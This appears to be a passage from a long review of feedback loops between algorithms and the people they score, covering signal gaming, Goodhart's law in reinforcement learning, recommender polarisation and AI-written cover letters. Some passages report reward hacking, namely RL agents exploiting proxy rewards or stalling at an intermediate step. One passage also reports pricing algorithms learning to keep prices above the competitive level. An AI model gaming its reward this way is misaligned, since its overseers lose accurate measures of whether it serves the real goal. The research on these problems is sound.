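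In the paper's main numerical example, the two traits are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. Before the signal carries any reward, *x* equals *η*, so a regression gives it a weight of 1. Once the institution uses that weight, people game the signal, and a new regression gives only 0.5. The lower weight reduces gaming, so the next regressions give 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, eventually converging to 0.68. At that weight the institution's model is performatively stable, meaning that it fits the data it produces, but the best weight is lower, at 0.59.

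| Weight in use | Weight a new regression would give | Loss from poor information | Loss from not fitting the data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the signal) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.68 (keep refitting) | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (commit to underuse) | 0.74 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

Here, an institution that ignores the gaming does no better than one that ignores the signal. Refitting removes most of the loss, and committing to the lower weight removes about 9% of the remaining loss.

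The last improvement is possible because the loss from not fitting the data is at its minimum when the weight is 0.68, so a small cut in the weight barely raises that loss. The same cut immediately reduces gaming and makes the signal more informative. The added loss grows with the square of the cut, while the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a small enough cut always lowers the total loss.

The lower weight is hard to maintain, for the same reason that retraining moves away from the optimal model in the coin example. A regression on last year's data gives a weight of 0.74, which looks like an improvement until people respond to it. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data also loses business to banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the refitted weight, and suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete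 harder.

Refitting is a damping response in this example because gaming leads the institution to lower the weight, though not by enough. Under other conditions, an institution that cares only about accuracy can reinforce the gaming. Frankel and Kartik note that unscrupulous sellers may both buy more fake reviews and make worse products. Their fake reviews then narrow the gap in ratings between good and bad sellers, so each remaining fraction of a star marks a bigger difference in quality, and a regression gives ratings more weight. If *m* is 0.25 and the correlation between the two traits is −0.8, refitting raises the weight from 1 to 1.21 and eventually to about 1.26. Each increase makes fake reviews more profitable. The best weight is still below the refitted one, which Frankel and Kartik prove for any correlation short of perfect.

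The advice to underuse a signal depends on two assumptions. The first is that people differ in gaming ability. If an AI tool raised every applicant's score by ten points, an employer could subtract ten and lose no information, whereas a tool that only some applicants have makes scores harder to interpret. The second is that the institution cares mainly about the natural action. But a college might reasonably value the ability to prepare for a test, because that ability may help students later. In the example above, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the institution wants to detect, the institution should give the signal more weight than refitting would give it. The same can be true of a firm that values the extra effort itself.

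Putting less weight on a gameable feature can help even when it doesn't reduce gaming. In the setting of *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), better candidates can improve the features that cause good performance more easily than other candidates can. Shifting weight to those features makes people compete harder on them, and the better candidates are more likely to win that competition.

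### Does exploitation destroy its own pattern?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call an AI system solipsistic if its designers treat the world as something that doesn't respond to it. They describe such a system as *self-undermining* because exploiting the patterns it learned from past data gives everyone else a reason to change the behaviour that produced those patterns. The harder the system exploits a pattern, the sooner the pattern disappears.

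Their formal argument splits the effect of a small increase in exploitation into two parts:

change in performance = direct gain + (harm or benefit from others' changes × size of those changes)

Trivedi and colleagues assume that the direct gain is positive, that other parties respond smoothly and in their own interest, and that these responses hurt the system's performance. If the responses are large enough, the harm they cause outweighs the direct gain. The system then keeps looking better on historical data while doing worse in use. They expect the problem to grow with capability, because deeper exploitation gives others stronger reasons to adapt.

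The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that others' responses hurt the system. When creators padded their videos for a ranker that rewarded watch time, they increased what it was trained to maximise, so the second term was positive. The term is also positive in one of the paper's own examples. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and each seller's adaptation then raises the other sellers' profits. Buyers are worse off, but the algorithms are not undermining their own performance.

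In the linear loop, *s* is therefore negative for self-undermining and positive for joint amplification. Neither argument can establish the sign of *s* in a particular case.

The backfiring in Trivedi and colleagues also requires more than ordinary damping. A negative *s* shrinks the rise in the proxy but can't reverse it. Even a loop gain of −9 leaves a tenth of the original rise. For exploitation to backfire, the others have to react to the exploitation itself or stop using the signal. If a marketplace bans sellers for buying reviews, they make fewer sales than if they had sold honestly, and a polished cover letter is worthless to an applicant once the employer stops reading them.

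The sign of *s* can also change as a loop develops. For clicks on YouTube, *s* was positive at first and became negative once misleading titles had made clicks untrustworthy. A proxy may therefore be amplified for years before it collapses, so a continuing rise is not evidence against self-undermining.

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a capable system could predict how others will adapt and allow for it, as Frankel and Kartik's institution does when it commits to 0.59. They answer that a large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, that people react to being predicted, and that responses can combine in too many ways to model. They add that open societies would object to such prediction even if it worked, because people have a right to contest decisions that affect them. Their practical points are strongest for large, one-off changes, such as filling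 an economy with AI agents, because a country can't test several versions the way a search engine can test several weights on a signal and measure how much gaming each one attracts.

They also respond to the objection that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic failure of this kind. They point to political polarisation and to stock-market crashes involving automated trading, and argue that by the time the evidence is conclusive, the technology will be too entrenched to change. This argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help distinguish damping loops from reinforcing ones, which call for different precautions.

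### When a higher proxy does harm

A loop that raises a proxy by 2.5 units can be better than one that raises it by 1. If the angle between proxy and goal stays at 60 degrees in Braganza's picture, the extra 1.5 units of proxy add 0.75 units of the goal. But the relationship between proxy and goal tends to change as the proxy rises.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple example in which the value of a state of the world is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is *x*. Resources are limited, so the possible states are those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20 and neither *x* nor *y* is negative.

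The example starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, where the total value is 4. Spare resources allow *x* to rise to 4 while *y* stays at 2, which raises the value to 6. After that, increasing happiness (*x*) requires giving up beauty (*y*). The proxy, *x*, can still rise to 4.25, but only if *y* falls to zero, which lowers the value by 1.75, to 4.25.

In Neth's example, a rise of 1 in the proxy brings the value to 5, and both loops from the start of this section end lower. The damping loop raises the proxy by 0.625 and reaches 4.625. The amplifying loop aims for a rise of 2.5 but hits the limit and ends at 4.25. Damping also loses some value here because raising the proxy was still useful when the institution began to discourage it.

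All three loops leave the world better than at the start. But if the starting point is *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, the value is already 6, and maximising the proxy lowers it to 4.25. Neth generalises this difference in a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum and any state that reduces it to the minimum would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The proof builds on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that fully optimising such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. The proof applies to the long run and doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the question to proxies that include every feature but combine them wrongly, and gives a condition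 under which some of those are catastrophic too.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, give some idea of how common the decline is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues built small artificial worlds such as grids, trees and random networks. For each one, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below a peak it had reached at lower pressure.

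Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is represented by a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and all the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent's point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward nearly always rises too at first. When the point reaches a face, such as the resource limit in Neth's example, it has to move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may now lower the true reward.

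The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of worlds and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues chose, and nothing in those worlds adapts to the agent. It shows that a decline is common but not inevitable. It does not estimate how often proxies fail in hospitals or on video platforms.

A proxy that is nearly right can still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step as well as rewarding the real goal. If the goal is hard to reach, an agent earns the most proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step and collecting the small reward forever. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective. A measure that worked with human writers or billing clerks may therefore fail once better tools arrive.

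Some gaps between a proxy and its goal come from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning from data without accounting for its causal structure can itself separate the proxy from the goal. Loan applicants exploit such a gap when they open extra credit lines to look creditworthy.

Optimizing a proxy often helps at first, so an institution could stop once the goal begins to suffer. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in a fixed environment. Neth suggests a looser version for public policy, which requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Maier, Maier and David (2025), however, argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot tell in advance where the decline will begin. They add that when a model changes its environment,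 the regions of good performance move while the training algorithm is searching for them, but they leave this effect out of their main argument because research on it is too preliminary. When producers and the institution both adapt, a stopping point that was right last year may now be wrong.

### Is the proxy the thing that fails?

All of this assumes that the proxy has a definite goal to miss. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) presented proxy failure as an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals, from brains to bureaucracies. In a commentary on that article, *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, Fernández-Dols (2024) objects that the fault often lies with the goal. Aims such as justice or good education are abstract and have several meanings, so no single measure could capture them. Whether people call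 a proxy a success then depends on how willing a society is to keep up the illusion that it has achieved the aim, rather than on how accurate the measure is.

The objection doesn't affect the loop gain, because *p*, *r* and *s* describe only the proxy and the reward, and someone could measure all three without deciding what education is for. But it does count against drawing a single "true value" curve and stating where it starts to fall.

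Disagreement about true value is less of a problem for a claim that things have become worse. Neth's Actual Balance requires only an ordering of outcomes, which can have gaps, and doesn't require a number for true value. Two people who disagree about what makes research good may still agree that a department was better off before it began publishing the same paper five times.

Where people can't agree even on that, they may represent different interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) identifies three sources of misalignment: a badly chosen objective, information that the AI system has and the people it serves lack, and the question of who those people are. An advertiser and a viewer can have the same accurate figures for watch time and still disagree about whether a padded video is a failure.

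## How recommender systems, creators and users change one another

On a content platform, the ranker learns from what users do, users' tastes shift with what they see, and creators change what they make. In the two-sided loop, a single number *r* stood for the producers' response. On a platform, that response comes from both creators, who can supply more of what the ranker rewards, and users, who can come to like more of what it shows.

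### What the ranker learns from

Social media feeds mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want what such a ranker picks. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranker would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to retrieve the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

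The tweets the ranker chose were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. The preprint *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in both partisanship and hostility. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading these tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). They did not prefer the political tweets the ranker chose, although in Twitter's own experiments engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

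Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the collected tweets by how much users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views. The study examined one ranker choosing from existing tweets at one point in time, so it can't show a feedback loop operating, but it does show what kind of tweet a writer would have been rewarded for posting.

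A later audit suggests how a ranker might learn to make such choices. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They scored posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each user professed. Posts from the accounts a user followed tended to match the user's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For the values the ranker promoted, the correlation was −0.15.

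Epstein and colleagues' explanation centres on replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to things that didn't, and among Democrats the correlation between replying and fit with their values was slightly negative. X's ranker has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it, and argue with those too. This would be a reinforcing loop between the ranker and the user that doesn't depend on creators. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested it causally, and their data on participants' own engagement come from only 149 people.

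### How tastes move, and how users resist

In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After each click, the person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the opinion in the recommended item.

Suppose the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, and a person who starts at −1 keeps clicking on items at +1. The first click moves them to −0.4, and after many clicks they settle at about −0.14. They stop there because their original opinion pulls them back as hard as the recommendations pull them forward.

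A user who notices the drift can click less. In the model, users who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion. Those who cut back only when the drift passes a chosen limit end up within that limit and still get some enjoyment from the platform. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite large surveys finding that people do act strategically towards recommenders. But Milli and colleagues cite research in which users struggled to make their feeds match their stated preferences, even when the platform gave them controls for it.

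Strategic clicking also changes the ranker's data. When someone skips a video they would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it, the ranker records a lack of interest. Clicks then reflect both what people like and how carefully they manage their feeds, much as test scores in Frankel and Kartik's work reflect both knowledge and access to coaching. Strategic clicking weakens the ranker's influence over users' tastes, but it also makes the ranker worse at finding what they want.

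### The creator game

Many recommenders represent each user and each item by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. The better an item's arrow lines up with a user's, the higher its match score *s*. A common way to turn scores into recommendations is the *softmax* rule, which shows item *i* with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*τ*)

The *temperature* *τ* controls how random the choice is. Users nearly always get the best match when *τ* is close to zero, and a nearly random item when it is high. Engineers add randomness, which they call exploration, to learn about items and tastes they have little data on.

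Creators who know this rule can choose what to make in response. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) describes an *exposure game*, in which each creator tries to maximise the share of users who see their work. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024), creators instead try to maximise engagement, which is exposure multiplied by how well the item matches the user who sees it. Both papers study Nash equilibria, in which no creator can gain by changing their own work while the others keep theirs.

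The choice of payoff can decide whether creators specialise. Suppose 60% of users like only cooking videos and 40% like only chess videos. Two creators both make cooking videos, and one is considering a switch to chess.

| Payoff | Ranking | Payoff from staying with cooking | Payoff from switching to chess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Always the best match | 0.5 | 0.4 | Both make cooking videos |
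| Engagement | Always the best match | 0.3 | 0.4 | One of each |
| Engagement | Random | 0.3 | 0.2 | Both make cooking videos |

If two creators both make cooking videos and are rewarded for exposure, chess fans who are shown those videos still count as an audience, so neither creator has a reason to switch to chess. If they are rewarded for engagement, showing cooking videos to chess fans earns them nothing, and a creator gains by switching. Random ranking removes that gain because it shows most of the chess videos to people who like cooking.

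Acharya and colleagues prove a more general version of the second row. If every user has at least some interest in every feature of the embedding and users' tastes are varied enough, each creator at equilibrium aims at a single feature. A better match between an item and a user's tastes raises both the chance that the ranker shows the item and the engagement it gets once shown, so the payoff rises faster and faster as the match improves. A creator who splits effort between two features therefore earns less than one who commits to the better of them. The features are directions the algorithm has found in the data and may not correspond to genres a person would name.

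In their experiments with data on films, music and clothing rental, a higher temperature led creators to make more similar content and left both creators and users worse off. Hron and colleagues also found that a higher temperature made content more similar in the exposure game. They prove that at a high enough temperature, it is almost an equilibrium for every creator to aim at the average user. At low temperatures, creators seek out and defend niches, but there may be no stable arrangement, so they could keep changing their work forever.

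These results assume that creators are rational and well informed. Hron and colleagues think the least realistic assumption is that creators control exactly where their work lands in the embedding, because in practice creators change a title or a topic and see what happens. The games also hold the ranker and users' tastes fixed, so only the creators adapt.

A platform can also influence creators through what it pays them. Most payment schemes reward creators for matching users better, and the total payment rises whenever any creator's match improves. In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a platform with one large group of users and many small ones. They prove that every such scheme loses at least 1/*K* of the achievable welfare at every equilibrium, where *K* is the number of items shown to a user, because too many creators compete for the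 largest group. Their remedy, a damping response, is to reduce the total payment for serving a group once so many creators compete for it that welfare suffers. With the right formula, the best possible outcome becomes an equilibrium, though this has so far been tested only in simulations.

### Effort and output

Creators also choose how much work to put into each item. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that can't judge new content before recommending it, so it relies on the creator's record. Making something good takes effort now but improves the creator's chance of being recommended later.

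The standard learning algorithms Hedge and EXP3 weaken this reward over time. They make smaller adjustments as they gather data, so one good video has less effect on a creator's future recommendations. Creators also value future audiences less than present ones. Eventually the extra recommendations aren't worth the effort, and Hu and colleagues prove that effort at equilibrium tends to zero. If the cost of effort grows with its square and the size of the adjustments shrinks as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, then the upper limit on effort under Hedge is ten times lower after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Under EXP3 it is about three times lower.

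Hedge and EXP3 are no-regret algorithms, the same family that Farina and Perdomo used to find stable mixtures of models. The two results are compatible because regret is measured on the content that creators actually made. An algorithm can therefore have almost no regret on a catalogue of poor videos, even if a different algorithm would have led creators to make good ones.

Hu and colleagues also show how to restore effort by modifying the algorithm to punish creators for low-quality content, an idea they take from content moderation. Effort then stays above a fixed level however long the platform runs, although that level is lower when there are more creators. A more elaborate version also accounts for what different users want. The punishments need careful design because creators who plan ahead also respond to possible future penalties. The model leaves out other reasons to make good videos,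 such as pride or a following outside the platform, so it is better at explaining why the incentive weakens than at predicting the quality of content on a real platform.

Creators' output can rise as its variety falls, or fall as its variety rises. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each creator sticks to one subject and decides only how often to post. Under these assumptions, more precise matching pleases users but reduces output.

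A small example shows why precise ranking can lead creators to post less. Take two creators and two equal groups of users, each group preferring a different creator. If a creator posts *x* videos and has a share *p* of a group's attention, one more video adds about *p*(1 − *p*)/*x* to that share. Under random ranking, *p* is 0.5 for both groups and the total gain is 0.5/*x*. If precise ranking gives each creator 90% of one group's attention and 10% of the other's, the total gain is only 0.18/*x*, because each creator already has nearly all the attention of one group and can hardly reach the other. If each video costs the same to make, both creators post 64% fewer videos than under random ranking.

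Field studies support the idea that creators respond to exposure. In one described by Yao and colleagues, creators on a leading video platform made significantly more videos when their work received extra exposure, with no loss of quality. In a field experiment on another large platform, ranking by popularity raised viewing but could lower production. So exploration may give a platform more videos that are also more alike. None of these models lets creators choose subject, effort and quantity together, so it is hard to know which effect would dominate.

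### When users and creators both move

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let users and creators adapt at the same time. Each user *u* and creator *v* is an arrow of length 1, and three things happen in every round:

1. The ranker shows each user one creator, for example by the softmax rule.
2. The user's arrow becomes *u* + *afv*, rescaled to length 1. Here *a* is the user's rate of change and *f* is the impact of the content, which is positive if the user likes it (the two arrows are less than 90° apart) and negative if they dislike it.
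3. The creator looks at everyone who was shown their work and moves at rate *b* towards those who liked it and away from those who didn't.

If a user at 0° sees a creator at 60°, with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and an impact of 1, the user's arrow turns by 8.9° and the creator's by 4.7°.

| Who moves | Gap after one round | Gap after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| User only | 51.1° | 43.2° |
| Creator only | 55.3° | 50.8° |
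| Both | 46.3° | 35.2° |

In the first round, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, because each party responds to the other's position before the round began. After two rounds, the sum of the separate effects would have left a gap of 34.0°. The joint effect is slightly smaller than that sum, because each party has less distance left to cover as the two get closer. For a single pair, mutual adaptation therefore closes the gap faster but doesn't amplify the separate effects, and either party would eventually close the gap alone.

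Dislike pushes a user and a creator apart. If they start 120° apart, one round of joint movement widens the angle to 133.7°. Lin and colleagues prove that when there are many users and creators, these attractions and repulsions lead from almost any starting point to either a single cluster containing everyone or two clusters pointing in exactly opposite directions, however many dimensions of taste there are.

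The theorem requires every creator always to have at least some minimum chance of being shown to every user. The size of *f* must stay between a positive minimum *f*₀ and 1, and creators must respond equally strongly to every like or dislike. *a* must also be below ½, and *b* at most *af*₀/2. The example above only just satisfies the last condition. Lin and colleagues assume these limits on *a* and *b* only to simplify the proof, and their simulations polarised without them.

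The proof shows that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations would lead to polarisation. Since every recommendation has a positive chance, such a sequence will eventually occur, and a polarised system stays polarised. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. In a system with 50 creators, 100 users and a temperature of 1, the softmax rule guarantees each possible recommendation only a 0.27% chance, so the guaranteed chance of any particular set of 100 recommendations is about 10⁻²⁵⁷. Simulations provide the evidence that polarisation can happen quickly, as nearly all those of a system of that size polarised within 1,000 rounds.

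Models in which only users or only creators adapt preserve some variety in the long run. If only users adapt, the catalogue keeps its original variety, and in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model each user stops partway between their own opinion and the recommended one. If only creators adapt, they may find niches or crowd around the average user, but users' tastes stay as varied as before. When both adapt, neither side remains a fixed source of variety, and the main harm is a narrower range of tastes and content across the whole platform.

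However, part of this contrast comes from other differences between the models. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's users are always drawn back towards their original opinions, while users in the dual-influence model are not. When Lin and colleagues fixed some dimensions of each user's taste, to represent traits such as age, the system polarised less. They suggest that such fixed traits are one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

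### Why a narrower feed can keep the catalogue varied

Recommender systems often diversify a feed by mixing in some random items or giving extra credit to items unlike those the user has recently seen. Neither method prevents polarisation in the dual-influence model, because every creator can still reach every user and so the theorem still applies. Mixing can speed up polarisation, because creators who are all shown to much the same audience move towards the same average.

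*Top-k* recommendation, by contrast, considers only the *k* creators who match a user best. All the others have a zero chance of being shown, so separate groups of users and creators can form and stop influencing one another. Lin and colleagues prove that a system with *n* creators can then remain in *n*/*k* clusters (rounded down) forever. With 50 creators and *k* = 5, that allows ten clusters instead of two. The proof shows only that such arrangements last once they exist, so whether a system reaches one is a question for simulation. These are the results at a temperature of 1:

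| Creators considered for each user (*k*) | Average match of recommendations | Polarisation of creators |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The last column is the average absolute value of the cosine between two creators' arrows, so it equals 1 when all creators are identical or opposite. Creators placed at random in ten dimensions would average about 0.27. With *k* = 1, therefore, the catalogue stays about as varied as it was at the start, but each user sees almost no variety.

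How a platform narrows the feed strongly affects how much variety remains. When Lin and colleagues removed only the items a user would dislike, nearly everyone ended up in one cluster, probably because nothing was left to push people apart. A much stricter cutoff, which allowed only creators within 45° of the user, preserved variety about as well as a small *k*.

Platforms could measure diversity by the average distance between creators, but polarisation can also raise that average, which is about 1.0 for two equal and opposite camps and 0 for a single camp. In a simulation that started from real film ratings, a stronger diversity bonus raised the average distance while the system became more polarised, so an engineer tracking only that figure would have thought the bonus was working.

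Real platforms combine these designs. YouTube first filters out items that are unlikely to interest a user, as top-*k* does, and Kuaishou adds a little random traffic. This model does not justify removing exploration, because it leaves out new creators who need a first audience and the effect of exposure on how much creators produce.

### Diversity at one moment and over time

Simulations of shopping and music listening have given conflicting results about diversity, even within one research group. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the loop broadens what each person buys while concentrating total demand on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, February 2026) found that whether the loop broadens what each person buys depends on what one compares.

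The newer study uses the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of choices under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. An *adoption rate* sets how often people take a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves, and the researchers tried rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates generally had more diverse consumption, especially on Last.fm. But in each of Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate, although higher rates made it start higher.

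Total demand also became more concentrated. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of sales across products from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, where 0 means all products sell equally and 1 means a single product gets every sale. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases. On Last.fm the overlap rose by at most about 15%.

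The decline in individual diversity also occurs when nobody follows the recommenders' suggestions, so it isn't good evidence that recommenders cause harm. The simulated people choose mainly from products that are popular or that they have bought before, and this habit alone can narrow their consumption. The measure of individual diversity also records only how evenly someone spreads their choices over the items they use, so a listener who starts playing the same ten artists more evenly counts as more diverse. The simulations can't test the prediction that users and creators together lose more variety than either would alone, because the simulated creators never adapt.

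### When a ranking change reaches the creators

Facebook changed how it ranked its main feed in 2018, and the people who made the posts responded. Hron and colleagues recount two examples from 2021 reporting by Hagey and Horwitz. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, political messaging became more negative after the update.

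If the ranker rewarded divisive posts and political parties then wrote more of them, users would have had more divisive posts to react to, and the ranker would have had more reactions to learn from. That would be joint amplification, as described in the previous section. But the evidence is journalistic and includes no comparison with a country or period in which the ranking stayed the same. Polish politics might have become more negative for other reasons, and a publisher that loses traffic has a motive to criticise the new formula. The episode makes it plausible that creators responded to the ranking, but it doesn't show how large the response was.

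### What experiments on users can miss

Randomised experiments give much stronger evidence about how feeds affect their readers, and some have found little effect on political attitudes. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on those attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a feed quickly reshapes its readers' politics. It is compatible with the results of Milli and colleagues, who measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, because those feelings could fade or be too small to matter among everything else that shapes a person's politics.

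Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment that compared three feeds over two months, using roughly 20 million posts and weekly surveys. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third demoted extremely frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic while promoting constructive dialogue. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

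Experiments like these assign users to different feeds, and Hron and colleagues give two reasons why this can miss how creators respond. A platform can't easily assign creators to separate groups, because one creator's posts reach users in every group. Creators also take time to notice a change and adapt, often longer than the test lasts.

If Facebook had tried its 2018 formula on 1% of users, a Polish party would have had little reason to rewrite its posts for such a small part of its audience. If it had rewritten them anyway, users with the old formula would also have seen the new posts, so comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect.

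In the linear loop, if the feedback runs through creators and the loop gain is 0.6, a short experiment on users would measure the initial rise of 1 in the proxy but miss the further rise of 1.5. With a gain of −0.6, it would still measure a rise of 1, but the final rise would be only 0.625. A platform that tested a feed like Northwestern's third one could therefore be too pessimistic about it if frequent posters would tone down their posts to win back their audience, or too optimistic if they would find a new way to attract attention that the ranker doesn't penalise.

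The same reasoning applies to political attitudes. When a short experiment finds no effect, that is good evidence that switching one person's feed does little to change that person's politics within a few months. It can't rule out a slower change in what parties and publishers produce, because both groups in the experiment would be exposed to that change. Nor is it evidence that such a change has happened, which would require evidence about the creators themselves.

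## When AI makes a signal cheap and the institution stops trusting it

An employer choosing among strangers can't watch them work first, so it has to judge them by their applications. Applications are useful evidence only while good ones are harder for some people to produce than for others, and language models remove much of that difference.

### Why effort can reveal ability

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such evidence works, using education as his main example. A *costly signal* can reveal ability even if it is useless in itself, as long as able people can produce it with less effort or expense than others.

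Suppose an able programmer can read a job post and write a tailored cover letter in 10 minutes, while a weaker one needs 30. If employers favour tailored letters, sending one might be worth 20 minutes of a worker's time. Then only able programmers gain by sending one, so employers are right to favour applicants who do.

If both programmers have a language model that writes the letter in one minute, both gain by sending one, so employers can no longer learn anything about an applicant from a tailored letter. Employers stop favouring such letters, and the 20-minute benefit disappears. Applicants keep sending them because they take almost no time and a generic letter might look careless.

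A tool that sped everyone up by the same factor would do less damage. If the times fell to 1 and 3 minutes, employers could ask for ten times as much, such as a detailed plan for the job, and the times would return to 10 and 30 minutes. Employers would have more to read, but they could still tell the two programmers apart. Asking for more doesn't help once both programmers need the same amount of time.

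### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a marketplace for short remote jobs. Workers bid a price and attach a letter, and the site ranks the bids by a reputation score based mainly on past work and reviews. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the letters on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions assess how well the letter engages with the particular job, such as whether the worker understands the goal of the task, and these count double. The other four cover general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. A letter that is nearly identical to another from the same worker gets no points on the first five. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

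The study measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this averaged only about a minute and a half. But the average job drew 29 applications, so most failed and workers had to spend that time repeatedly.

| | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Change in score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's AI tool, −0.24 with it |
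| Price cut that would help a bid as much as raising the score by one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The time a worker spent still predicted a five-star result in 2024, almost as strongly as before. But employers can't see that time, and the letter was no longer a good guide to it. Letter scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, but the differences were less informative. The five-star results cover only workers whom employers hired, and the 2024 estimate is based on about 1,700 of them.

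### One tool, launched on one day

A comparison across several years can't separate the effects of AI writing from those of everything else that changed. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies a single event on the same site. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a tailored letter in one click, and gave it to everyone with a Plus subscription or higher. Employers couldn't see who had access to the tool or who used it.

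Cui and colleagues collected 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, over eight months around the launch. They measured tailoring by the overlap between the words of a cover letter and those of the job post, giving unusual words more weight. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations compared with workers without access. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations.

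The tool helped people who already wrote tailored letters the least, so it narrowed the gap between good and bad writers and made it harder for employers to tell them apart.

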